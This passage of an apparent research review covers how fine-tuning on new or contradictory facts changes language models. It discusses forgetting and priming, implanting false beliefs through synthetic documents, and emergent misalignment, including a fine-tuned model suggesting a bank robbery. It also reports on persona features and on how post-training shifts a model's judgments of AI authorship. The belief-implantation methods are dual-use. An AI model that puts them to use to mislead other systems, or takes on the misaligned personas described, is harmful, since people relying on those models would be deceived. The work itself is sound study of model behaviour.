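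The biographies were also more alike than the statements in the other study. Every person had the same six attributes, described in sentences built from similar templates, and the answers for new and old people came from the same set. Palit and colleagues found an early collapse only when the new answers came from one part of the range, which does not seem to have been true here. Their explanation, a common shift towards the favoured answers, therefore does not fit this case well.

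The findings disagree partly because Clemente and colleagues counted correct answers, whereas Zucchet and colleagues mostly tracked the loss. A network's loss can rise to the level of a network that has learned none of the facts while its most probable answer is still sometimes right. This happened with the biography network, which kept some of its accuracy.

Neither study varied these factors one at a time. A direct test would fine-tune one copy of the biography network on new people and another on changed attributes for an equal number of old people, using the same number of steps. Repeating this with 8,000, 64,000 and 128,000 people in the original data would show whether contradiction does additional harm and whether crowding hides it. Until then, the result for GPT-2 small is good evidence that contradictions can be much more harmful than new facts, but it does not support the claim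 that language models can safely learn any fact that doesn't contradict what they already know.

### How far a surprising word spreads

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) measured where the new information turned up, whereas both earlier studies measured what a network lost. In one of their texts, hurricanes bring people together and the resulting joy is associated with the colour vermilion. A model trained on this text also began to give "vermilion" as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this priming, after the psychological effect in which an earlier experience influences a later response.

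They had the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro write 1,320 texts around 12 keywords, three each for colours, places, jobs and foods. The 110 texts for each keyword ranged from plain true statements through exaggerations and falsehoods to randomly ordered words. In a separate run for each text, the researchers inserted it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight examples while the model trained on other material. They then gave the model unrelated openings on the same theme, such as "The color of sand typically is", and calculated

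*S* = E[*P*ₐfₜₑᵣ(keyword) / *P*_before(keyword)],

where the two probabilities are those of the keyword after and before training, and E is the average over the openings. A score of 100 means that the keyword became 100 times more probable on average. Such a ratio can look dramatic for a word that remains rare, but higher scores also meant that the models produced the keyword more often.

Of the measurements taken before training, the probability of the keyword in its own text best predicted priming, ahead of properties such as the text's length and overall loss. When this probability was below about one in a thousand, training made the keyword more likely in answers to unrelated questions, and above that level it hardly did. The relation also holds among texts with the same keyword, where the test questions and their starting probabilities are identical, so it can't be merely the result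 of rare words such as "vermilion" having more room to rise in probability.

Surprise predicted priming in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, during both continued pretraining and instruction fine-tuning. The effect appeared after a model had seen a text only three times, with 20 batches between presentations. Priming was much weaker on other themes, so "vermilion" spread to questions about colour far more than to questions about countries or jobs. When the researchers put the text in the prompt instead of training on it, surprise predicted priming much less well.

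A simple version of the Pluto and Neptune case suggests one possible mechanism. A token's score is related to the logarithm of its odds, so raising a keyword's probability from 0.00001 to one half increases its score by about 11.5, whereas raising it from 0.1 to one half increases the score by 2.2. Suppose that another question's representation overlaps with this one's by 0.5, so the keyword's score on that question rises by half as much. The keyword's odds on that question then grow about 316-fold in the first case and threefold in the second.

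On this account, priming should rise in step with memorisation of the text. Sun and colleagues tested this over the first five training steps and found that it did in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma. They say they still don't understand the mechanism. They do have evidence that surprise is a cause, because rewriting the texts to make the keyword more predictable reduced priming, though such rewriting also changes other features of the text.

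Not all the texts that caused priming were contradictions, which suggests that surprise matters whether it comes from a falsehood or an unusual context. A contradictory answer is nearly always surprising, so priming could be one way in which contradictions damage unrelated facts. In the experiments of Clemente and colleagues, for instance, a model that had learned a new religion for Edwin of Northumbria might give that religion when asked about other people's. Examining the damaged models' wrong answers would help to test this, because most of them should come from the contradictory statements if priming was responsible.

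### What lost answers leave undecided

A fall in recall from 93% to 18% is not enough to show which of the four outcomes took place. Training on the contradictory facts may have overwritten hundreds of others one by one, or pushed the output towards the new answers while the old associations remained. It may also have disordered the representations themselves, like the shattering that Nishi and colleagues found after edits. Priming is equally ambiguous. "Vermilion" could spread because the representations of colour questions have moved or because the readout now favours the word for all of them.

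Zucchet and colleagues came closest to locating the change. Their network's attention patterns changed very little during fine-tuning, so it still used the words of a person's name to predict an attribute. The researchers then trained a small network with 256 hidden neurons and no attention to match 8,192 random vectors to 30 possible answers. Training it on new pairs reproduced the main features of the collapse. This suggests that the damage in the transformer was probably in the feed-forward layers, but the old associations could still be there beneath the new ones.

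Retraining on a sample of the old facts would help to show whether the damaged GPT-2 small lost them or only lost access to them. A researcher could retrain it on 200 of the 2,000 old facts and test it on the other 1,800. The facts are unrelated, so the 200 could not teach the model the rest. If recall of the 1,800 rose sharply, the model must have kept much of the information. Little recovery would be weaker evidence that the information was gone, because the retraining might itself disturb the facts it was meant to recover.

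None of these studies tested a model released in 2025 or 2026. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and GPT-J from 2021, and the models in the priming experiments are from 2023 and 2024. The relation between surprise and priming is the finding most likely to apply to newer models, because it held in three model families with different training data. The size of the losses is much less certain, since it depended on the number of facts, the neurons updated and probably the learning rate.

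Such damage may be less likely in a larger model, but it is also harder to see. Suppose a model stores ten million facts and an update destroys 1% of them at random. A test that tracks 2,000 facts would show a loss of about 20, which is easy to dismiss as noise, although the model has lost 100,000. Clemente and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results for GPT-2 XL, in which new facts seemed to do even less harm than in the small model. A convincing test on a current model would need a broad sample of what it knew before the update, and a control update of the same length on new facts that are as surprising as the contradictory ones.

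## Large models taught things they believe to be false

The experiments with GPT-2 could not show whether a model that gives a newly trained answer treats it as true or only repeats it. Slocum and colleagues studied this question in much larger models, using far more text per claim. They measured what they call belief depth by testing whether a model applies a claim in tasks that depend on it only indirectly, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether it represents the claim the way it represents ordinary truths. "Belief" here is shorthand for these three properties.

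### Documents from a world where the claim is true

Their main method, synthetic document fine-tuning, starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, including evidence for it and some of its consequences. Hase and colleagues pointed out that a one-sentence edit leaves questions open, and the longer description settles some of them. If the claim were that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, for example, the description could specify whether a year would still have the same length. A language model then lists kinds of documents that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, proposes ideas for each kind, writes the documents and revises them once.

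For each claim, Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents (about 20 million tokens) and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each synthetic document began with the same tag, which the model saw but was not trained to predict. Models trained without the tag and the web pages tended to mention the claim in answers to loosely related questions, much as "vermilion" spread in the priming experiments.

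The 24 false claims fell into four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Claims | Example | What the claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Assad's forces crushed the Syrian uprising of December 2024 | Nothing in the model's training data |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of a particular event |
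| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic knowledge of the world |

Clemente and colleagues would call claims of the first grade novel and the rest dissonant, insofar as the model had learned their true versions. On most tests, the probability that the unaltered model gave to the false option explained about 60% of the variation between claims.

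Models adopted most of the plausible claims after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Slocum and colleagues then kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. Using more prompts hardly changed the models' answers to direct questions but greatly improved their use of the claim in indirect tasks. This suggests that broad integration depends on seeing a claim in many contexts, which the short statements given to GPT-2 did not provide.

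The apparent authority of the sources made little difference. Replacing invented people and institutions with famous ones, or removing them, left the results about the same. Li and colleagues had found that the style of a text affects which version a model favours, but they trained their models on equal numbers of texts for two conflicting versions, whereas all 40,000 synthetic documents here gave the same version.

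### Using a claim and defending it

Slocum and colleagues classed the false baking temperature of 450 °F as egregious. They tested whether a model applied it by asking for a program to run a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one. Models trained on documents used most of the false claims in all three kinds of task, as did unaltered models given a persuasive prompt. AlphaEdit, an editing method derived from MEMIT, largely failed. The comparison puts AlphaEdit at some disadvantage because the method writes associations between a subject and an object, so the researchers had to split each rich description into single sentences.

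Under pressure, models prompted with false claims often gave them up, whereas models trained on documents usually kept them, except for some of the egregious ones. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. In others, they asked it to find the error in a text that stated the claim, or had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Longer reasoning hardly helped a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B recover the truth, and the model switched between the false claim and the truth during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Slocum and colleagues caution that such models may not have been trained to question their own factual beliefs, so later models could do better.

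The model trained on the inverse-cube law used that false law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This resembles the outcome in which a network keeps both versions and the kind of question determines which one it uses. A test with only physics problems would not have shown that the original version survived.

### Representations of the implanted claims

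The general truth probes classified most implanted claims as true and the original facts as false. The main exceptions were again egregious claims. This result rules out plain suppression for most claims. However, a persuasive prompt had produced the same reversal without changing the weights.

By contrast, the adversarial probes still classified most of the implanted falsehoods in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as false. The exceptions were every claim dated after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five plausible claims about earlier events. The later claims had no old version to displace, so they are weak evidence about conflict. The three earlier ones are better evidence that an implanted version can become linearly indistinguishable from a truth, provided the small model had learned the real outcome.

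Slocum and colleagues stress that a model may still believe a claim that such a probe can separate, because the documents' wording, which often expresses surprise, may leave a mark unrelated to truth. When the researchers left out the implanted truths, which control for such marks, the probe detected more of the false claims about earlier events. Models could use the same mark. When asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, they often named the implanted claim. A capable model might therefore learn to distrust claims that carry this mark.

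Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for signs of doubt using a Jacobian lens, a fitted linear map that translates activations in the middle of a model into the words those activations favour in the output. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared while versions of Qwen3-8B processed answers based on false claims. These words appeared for false claims in general, but not for the claim each version had been trained on.

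This makes it less likely that the model was stating the claim while internally marking it as false. It also shows that training had not simply removed the model's ability to flag falsehoods. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because a model would not assert false claims it had not been trained on, so the researchers had it read another model's answers instead. A model might also represent doubt in a form that the chosen words do not capture.

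Finding out what a model believes remains difficult after fine-tuning. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers check an implanted belief with essentially the same methods they would use on an unmodified model. In both cases, the model may be playing a role or may believe the claim only in some contexts.

### Effects on other beliefs

If a model comes to believe a false claim, its other beliefs should shift too. The forum study *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tested this in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights, using three false claims: the baking instructions, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and the idea that arithmetic results depend on location. A probe assigned each of 40 simple statements, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China", a probability of being true. The table gives the average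 probability for the true statements and then for the false ones.

| Fine-tuning data | 3B: true / false | 8B: true / false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 / 0.08 | 0.90 / 0.02 |
| Cake baking | 0.94 / 0.18 | 0.83 / 0.04 |
| New dwarf planet | 0.96 / 0.17 | 0.76 / 0.03 |
| Variable arithmetic | 0.92 / 0.14 | 0.70 / 0.03 |
| Travel bookings | – | 0.91 / 0.04 |
| Helpful conversations | – | 0.92 / 0.03 |
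| Mathematics problems | – | 0.80 / 0.05 |

The gap between the ratings of true and false statements narrowed after every false claim, and retraining the probe on the altered model did not restore it. The smaller model rated falsehoods as more likely, while the larger one became less confident about truths. The study describes this as a loss of linear separability, but the averages do not show this, since a classifier could still separate statements rated around 0.70 from others rated around 0.03 without error. It is also unclear whether falsehood caused the narrowing, because ordinary mathematics problems narrowed the gap in the 8B model by 0.13, close to the average of 0.15 for the false claims.

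The study also compared the models' ratings of statements that each claim should make more likely with ratings of their negations. In the 3B model, ratings of the related statements rose for all three claims, but ratings of unrelated statements changed too. The 8B model was more selective. After the baking documents, its rating of the target claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47, while its ratings of the related statements fell by 0.02. Only the arithmetic claim changed both sets of ratings as expected, raising the related statements by 0.16 and lowering their negations by 0.26.

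For the baking claim, this looks more like local overwriting than restructuring. The evidence is weak because some of the related statements followed only loosely from the claims. One was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025, which a new dwarf planet would make only slightly more likely.

The statements that started with extreme ratings changed most, which the study presents as evidence that confidence does not make a belief stable. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since a probability near 0 or 1 can move far in only one direction. But unrelated statements did not show the same trend, so the limits of the scale do not explain all of it.

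Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about a single false claim became much worse at distinguishing real things from fictional ones. They asked models whether each of 24 real and 24 fictional entities was real or fictional, then subtracted the average probability of "real" for the fictional entities from that for the real ones. This difference shrank considerably after training, while any changes in scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning were within the noise. Learning that one falsehood is true may therefore weaken a more general distinction between fact and invention.

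### Text that admits it is false

Slocum and colleagues also labelled the training documents as false. Some documents began with a notice that they were synthetic and meant to instil a false belief, and others added a summary of which parts were untrue. These labels weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on the rest. The original model easily recognised the documents as untrustworthy when asked about them, so being able to spot a falsehood evidently does not prevent a model from learning it during training.

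A different set-up did prevent implantation. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's messages) described the false world and told the model to pretend it was real. When they removed this prompt for testing, the model no longer gave the false answers. They suggest that training changed a part of the model used for role-play but not its normal answers. In the terms used for contradictory training data, the instruction would be a cue that selects the false version.

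A simpler possibility is that the model could already predict much of each answer from the false description in its prompt, so storing the claim in its weights would have done little to reduce the loss. Training on conversations with the same description but no instruction to pretend would help distinguish the two explanations. Either way, a model can state a claim during training without adopting it.

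### Misalignment from harmless errors

Training a model to state claims it does not believe may have wider effects on its behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on computer code with security flaws, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

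Much of that training data was harmful in itself. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) asked whether harmless errors could have the same effect if the model knew they were errors. A model wrote wrong answers to questions about school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, then rewrote them three times to make them more wrong. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 10 for wrongness, and the researchers sorted the answers into five grades. In an example from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, an answer in the mildest grade put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and one in the most extreme grade had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

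The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each grade separately, with correct answers as a control. They removed the instruction to answer wrongly, so the training data contained only ordinary questions and confident answers. They measured misalignment with Betley's questions and a second set from work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to Betley's questions rose from 4% at the mildest grade of wrongness to over 60% at the most extreme. In all four domains, the less probable the training answers were under the original model, the more misaligned the fine-tuned model became. The correlations were stronger than 0.8 on Betley's questions and 0.7 on the AISI set. Damage to the model's general abilities does not explain this, because general knowledge declined only slightly in some trivia runs, and the decline did not correspond to the grade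 of wrongness.

With only five grades per domain, though, any two quantities that change steadily with wrongness will correlate strongly. The extreme errors were also more absurd than the mild ones, and a model may learn to imitate a joker or a saboteur from the absurdity itself. Wang and colleagues did not find that misalignment rose with wrongness in GPT-4o, where subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Their scoring may have hidden part of the effect, because it counted absurd replies as incoherent rather than misaligned, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd replies.

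### Surviving belief in twelve facts

In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues changed one fact at a time, which is closer to a realistic update. They started with 20 facts and kept the 12 that the original model clearly treated as true, including Britain's departure from the European Union and a fact about Pluto. For each fact, they wrote 120 varied questions and generated three sets of answers. The control set stated the truth, and the other two stated the same false outcome but were generated from different instructions.

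For the "instructed-false" set, the researchers prompted the model to answer questions on the topic incorrectly, based on the false claim, and never to acknowledge that the claim was false. For the "immersive-false" set, the prompt described an alternative history in which the claim was true, including its consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true. The researchers again removed the prompts before fine-tuning, so any difference between the resulting models must come from the answers.

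To measure how far the old fact persisted, they applied a truth probe to matching true and false statements about it. Let *T* be the average score of the true statements, *F* that of the false ones, and *σ* the standard deviation of the scores on unrelated prompts. The margin is

*B* = (*T* − *F*) / *σ*.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this margin, when measured after fine-tuning, the surviving belief in the true fact. Suppose that statements that Britain left the European Union score 4, statements that it stayed score 1, and *σ* is 1.5. The margin is (4 − 1)/1.5 = 2. If training changes the two scores to 2 and 2.6, the margin falls to (2 − 2.6)/1.5 = −0.4, and the false outcome ranks above the true one.

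Every model trained on an instructed-false set gave the false outcome when asked, but some kept more of the old belief than others. Models that kept more of it were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on Betley's questions and 0.77 on the AISI questions. A model that had come to represent the false outcome as true behaved best. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues conclude that the misalignment seems to come from internal inconsistency, in which a model asserts something it still represents as false.

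The immersive-false sets usually pushed the margin below zero and caused less misalignment. The researchers report this for 11 of the 12 facts. Their fact-by-fact comparison shows a difference for all 12 with Betley's questions, and for all but the mitochondria fact with the AISI questions. If the two framings were equally harmful, a result at least as one-sided as 11 out of 12 would occur in about one in 160 experiments. The difference was greatest for Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and close to zero for three of the news events.

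Screening the data beforehand did not reveal the risk. Two content filters flagged at most about 2% of the answers in any false set, but at least three quarters of those in collections of bad medical and financial advice. The researchers also projected the answers onto persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. Both false sets scored higher than their true controls on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, but their scores were similar to each other. The instructed-false set did score higher than the other false set on sycophancy for all seven facts tested. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that this is because their instruction required a compliant tone.

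### Whether disbelief causes the misalignment

The comparison of framings is stronger evidence than the correlation across facts because it holds the claim constant. Facts differ in many ways besides surviving belief. For example, a claim about the largest ocean contradicts far more of what a model has read than one about a recent Nobel Prize, and that greater conflict could separately raise both the surviving belief and the misalignment.

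The sample is also small. With 12 facts, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with true values from about 0.35 to 0.93 under the usual assumptions. The Pluto model does not fit the pattern, since it was more misaligned than its surviving belief would predict. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues later repeat the figure of 0.96 in a sentence that excludes Pluto, so the main result may leave out the only clear exception. If the false claim was that Pluto is a planet, the probe may have found only a small margin between the two versions because many older texts describe Pluto as one, even though the model had learned which version was current. The researchers do not offer or test this explanation.

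A harder problem is that the probe gives opposite results in the two experiments. In the single-fact experiment, the most misaligned models were those whose probe scores still separated truth from falsehood. In the graded-answer experiment, the probe separated truth from falsehood less well as the answers became more wrong and the models more misaligned. The evidence that these models still believed the truth came from multiple-choice questions, on which they gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one.

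Villegas-Suarez and colleagues treat this disagreement between the probe and the answer probabilities as part of the inconsistency that causes misalignment. But a theory is hard to refute if misalignment can follow both when the probe favours the truth and when it stops doing so. The two measures may reflect different things. Training on a whole domain of absurd answers might disturb the truth direction in general, as the forum study suggests, whereas training on one fact might change only how the model represents that fact. Applying the same probe to unrelated statements in both sets of models would test this.

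At the same level of surviving belief, models trained on the immersive sets were less misaligned than those trained on the instructed sets, so something else in the answers must also have contributed to the misalignment. The instructed-false answers came from a model that was deliberately answering incorrectly, and their wording may have reflected this. A simple classifier that only counted words distinguished the two sets with 89% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to about 60% on a fact it had not trained on, so most of the differences it used were specific to each topic.

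The eight facts that the researchers discarded could have been a useful control. The original model had no belief in the true outcome of those events, so training it on answers that were false by instruction would not have contradicted anything it believed. If the resulting models had become just as misaligned, the cause would have been the style of the answers rather than the model's disbelief in them.

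A more direct test would change the model's belief and keep the answers the same. Researchers could implant a false claim in one model with synthetic documents, then fine-tune it and an unaltered model on the same instructed-false answers. If disbelief matters, the model that already accepts the claim should become less misaligned than the unaltered one. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not use synthetic documents and tested only Qwen and Gemma models.

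### New concepts or stronger old ones

Training a language model on claims it disbelieves could make it misaligned, because it has learned to imitate many kinds of speaker. When the training data gives a false answer, the model can reduce its loss by representing the claim as true or by acting more like a speaker who tells falsehoods. Similarly, the network in Barak and Loewenstein's model could correct an error by changing either its representation or its expectation.

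A small calculation shows why the original belief might matter. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the assistant it imitates is honest. An honest assistant that considers a claim false would assert it 1% of the time, and a deceptive one 50% of the time. Each assertion then multiplies the odds of honesty by 0.02, so they fall to about 2 to 1 after one assertion and 1 to 25 after two. If the honest assistant considered the claim true and asserted it as often as the deceptive one, the odds would stay at 99 to 1. Fine-tuning may push a model in the same direction, although it does not perform this exact calculation.

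Wang and colleagues looked for such speakers inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the model's activations for pretraining text, then compared how active each latent was before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. From the 1,000 latents whose activity increased most, they selected ten whose directions strongly affected misalignment when added to or subtracted from the model's activations. The most effective one represented a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

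Other studies also found that different training sets strengthen similar directions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Soligo and colleagues in which models trained on different narrow datasets arrived at nearly the same direction. In Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' own models, the traits that grew most with wrongness were dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning four open-weight models amplified features for deception and sarcasm and suppressed those for safety and the assistant's identity. Strengthening individual features made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

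These results favour the view that training mainly strengthens concepts the model already has. So does the speed of recovery. Wang and colleagues restored a model trained on insecure code with only 200 harmless examples, which would be surprising if retraining had to rebuild the assistant's normal character. This is a savings test, like those used for forgotten facts.

Vetter and colleagues also traced the persona features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers derived from them did. This may be because the assistant itself gives the harmful answers in the synthetic data, although the two kinds of text also differed in format and origin. If so, false claims in documents may carry less risk than the same claims in the assistant's replies.

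However, the autoencoder results cannot rule out new concepts, because Wang and colleagues' dictionary came from activations on pretraining text and could describe later changes only as mixtures of features it already contained. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning can also damage the model's collection of personas. When models played a range of characters, the activations of the model trained on insecure code varied along fewer directions than those of the original model or of one trained on secure code, especially in the last layers. On this account, a darker persona becomes stronger and the differences between personas also shrink, which would change how the concepts are arranged.

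## Released models before and after post-training

A base model, which has had only pretraining, continues text. Given a question, it may produce more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers turn it into an assistant through several stages, together called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations, and in later stages it learns to prefer answers that people or other models rate highly. Post-training therefore rewards answers that pretraining made unlikely, such as a polite refusal, on a scale that few experiments reach. OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning, for example, used about 940,000 conversations. Some developers release checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from before and after post-training, so outside researchers can compare them.

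Comparisons of released models before and after post-training don't control how the new data conflicts with the old. The data, text format and training objective all change between the two checkpoints, and nobody knows which conversations contradict which pretraining documents. A difference between the checkpoints therefore reflects post-training as a whole. The comparison can still show whether full-scale training changed what a model represents or only how it uses those representations. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches it a format and style.

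### Separating sensitivity from bias

In November 2026 Laubrock tested this idea on six base models with 4 to 12 billion weights and their post-trained versions: Gemma 3 in two sizes, Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5. For the last three, the developers had also released checkpoints from the stages in between. In the main task, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The score for each text was

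*s* = log *P*("AI") − log *P*("human"),

where *P* is the probability the model gave to each answer.

Accuracy would mix up how well a model distinguishes the texts and which answer it favours overall. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the two. Take every pair of one AI text and one human text, and let *A* be the share of pairs in which the AI text has the higher score. The model's sensitivity is

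*d′* = √2 · *z*(*A*),

where *z* converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A *d′* of 0 means guessing, a *d′* of 1 means that the AI text scores higher in 76% of pairs, and a *d′* of −1 means that it does so in only 24%. The criterion measures the bias:

*c* = −½ · [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

*H* is the share of AI texts that the model labels as AI, and *F* is the share of human texts that it labels as AI. A positive *c* indicates a bias towards the label "human".

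Adding 5 to every score would make the model answer "AI" much more often and lower *c*, but it would not change the order of any pair of scores. A bias therefore cannot produce a negative *d′*. When *d′* is negative, features typical of AI texts push the model towards "human".

### Judging who wrote a text

Linear probes showed that the models had the information they needed. At two thirds of the networks' depth, the median *d′* of the probes was 1.35 for chat messages cut to 25 words, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. Classifiers that only counted words did about as well, so much of this information was ordinary style and vocabulary.

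The models made little use of it in their answers. Many *d′* values were near zero, and the post-trained Qwen3 scored −1.01 on the newspaper segments. With identical prompts, the post-trained model was less sensitive than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons. The mean change in *d′* over the six models was −0.34 (95% interval −0.56 to −0.11). A drop of that size from chance would lower the share of correctly ordered pairs from 50% to about 40%. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, the decline on textbook summaries occurred during supervised fine-tuning, and later stages added little.

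The decline held on average, but individual results depended on the prompt's wording. Only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decrease with all three wordings that Laubrock tried. The scores also measure preferences that a user would rarely see. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

Post-training also changed how the models used a stated base rate. When the share of AI texts stated in the prompt goes from 20% to 80%, an ideal observer's log-odds that a text is by AI rise by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. The base models' scores rose by only 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, the scores of five of the six models rose by more than the ideal amount, by 3.67 to 10.93. Part of this increase comes from the post-trained models giving more extreme scores in general, since their scores also varied more from text to text.

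### Early layers, later positions

To find where the change occurred, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. If post-training had altered only the last processing steps, the upper layers would have determined the result. On the textbook summaries, Apertus had a *d′* of 0.43 before supervised fine-tuning and −0.04 after it. Eight base layers below 24 fine-tuned ones gave 0.59, and eight fine-tuned layers below 24 base ones gave −0.50. The weights in the early layers were therefore enough to produce the difference. Both hybrids scored outside the range of the two original checkpoints, so joining the layers may itself have affected the scores.

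Laubrock treats the positions after the text as the readout, whichever layer they are in, whereas a division by depth treats the later layers as the readout. In these prompts the question came after the text, and the early layers processed both, so a change in early layers can still be a change in readout.

Exchanging states between the base and fine-tuned checkpoints supports this interpretation. At layer 16 of 32, exchanging the states of the text changed almost nothing in either OLMo 2 or Apertus, whereas exchanging the states after the text transferred the whole difference. But by layer 16 the positions after the text have taken up information from it, so exchanging the text states there may come too late to have an effect. Exchanges in lower layers are more informative. In Apertus, exchanging the text states transferred between a fifth and two thirds of the difference in most layers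 up to the twelfth, while in OLMo 2 it transferred none of the difference at any layer.

### Negated statements

Post-training had the opposite effect on a task about truth. The models judged 748 pairs of negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", one true and one false in each pair. With this many pairs, *d′* cannot exceed 4.54.

| Model | Answers, base | Answers after supervised fine-tuning | Answers, final | Probe, base / final |
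|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 / 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 | 4.54 / 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | – | 3.46 | 4.54 / 4.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | – | 4.54 | 4.54 / 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 | 4.54 / 4.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | – | 4.54 | 4.54 / 4.54 |

The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" almost every time, with criteria of 2.6 and 3.0. If *H* and *F* are equal, a criterion of 2.6 means the model calls only about one statement in 200 true. Removing this bias would not have been enough to fix Apertus's answers, because its scores ranked false statements above true ones. Supervised fine-tuning corrected both models' answers, while the probes remained at their maximum. The Gemma results are less certain because the base models put only 18% to 32% of their probability on the two answer words.

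The probe scores don't establish Laubrock's conclusion that the base models already represented the combination of fact and negation but did not use it in their answers. Suppose a model ignores "not" and represents only whether the city is in the country. A negated statement is true exactly when the city is not in the country, so a probe trained on negated statements can still reach the maximum score by learning the reversal itself.

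A probe trained on plain statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", cannot learn the reversal from its training data. Laubrock found that such probes ranked negated statements the wrong way round in the base models, with a *d′* of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, new probes trained the same way ranked them correctly, with a *d′* of 0.69 in OLMo 2 and 3.05 in Apertus. The representation of negated statements had therefore moved relative to that of plain statements, at the position where the answer forms.

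A stricter test would train one linear probe on plain and negated statements together. A match makes a plain statement true but a negated one false, so if the model represents match and negation only as two separate directions, no linear probe can correctly classify all four combinations of the two. If a probe succeeded on the base model, that would be much better evidence that the model had already combined them before post-training.

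Exchanging states between the models also showed that fine-tuning had changed more than the readout. When the OLMo 2 base model received the fine-tuned model's states for the statement alone, at layer 12, its *d′* rose from 0.34 to 2.59, 82% of the way to the fine-tuned model's score on the same 100 pairs. The base model's upper layers could use the new representation without retraining. The transfer also worked when the statement came before the question, so the fine-tuned model must encode the statement itself differently. In the other three models tested, the statement's states transferred at most 19% to 45% of the improvement, depending on the model.

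The training data may explain why the two tasks changed in opposite directions. Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false in OLMo 2's fine-tuning data and estimated about 2,300 in Apertus's, but found no requests in either dataset to judge whether an AI had written a text. The search relied on word patterns, so it could have missed some requests. It also cannot show which conversations caused the repair.

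### Adding 2,000 judgments

Laubrock therefore ran a controlled experiment, training every copy of the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 conversations and some copies also on 1,994 judgments of who had written a German news text. The labels were correct, random, or based on the stereotype that formal writing comes from AI. The table gives the average *d′* over three runs.

| Test texts | No added judgments | Correct labels | Random labels |
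|---|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same news sources | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training with correct labels made the models much better at recognising AI-written news and textbooks, but worse than chance on chat messages. The signs of AI authorship differ between genres. A probe fitted to news in the base model ranked the chat messages backwards, and after training with correct labels, the models' scores for individual messages correlated with the probe's (rank correlation 0.68, compared with 0.04 after training with random labels). The models had learned to use a distinction that the base model already represented, and applied it to chat messages, where it was misleading.

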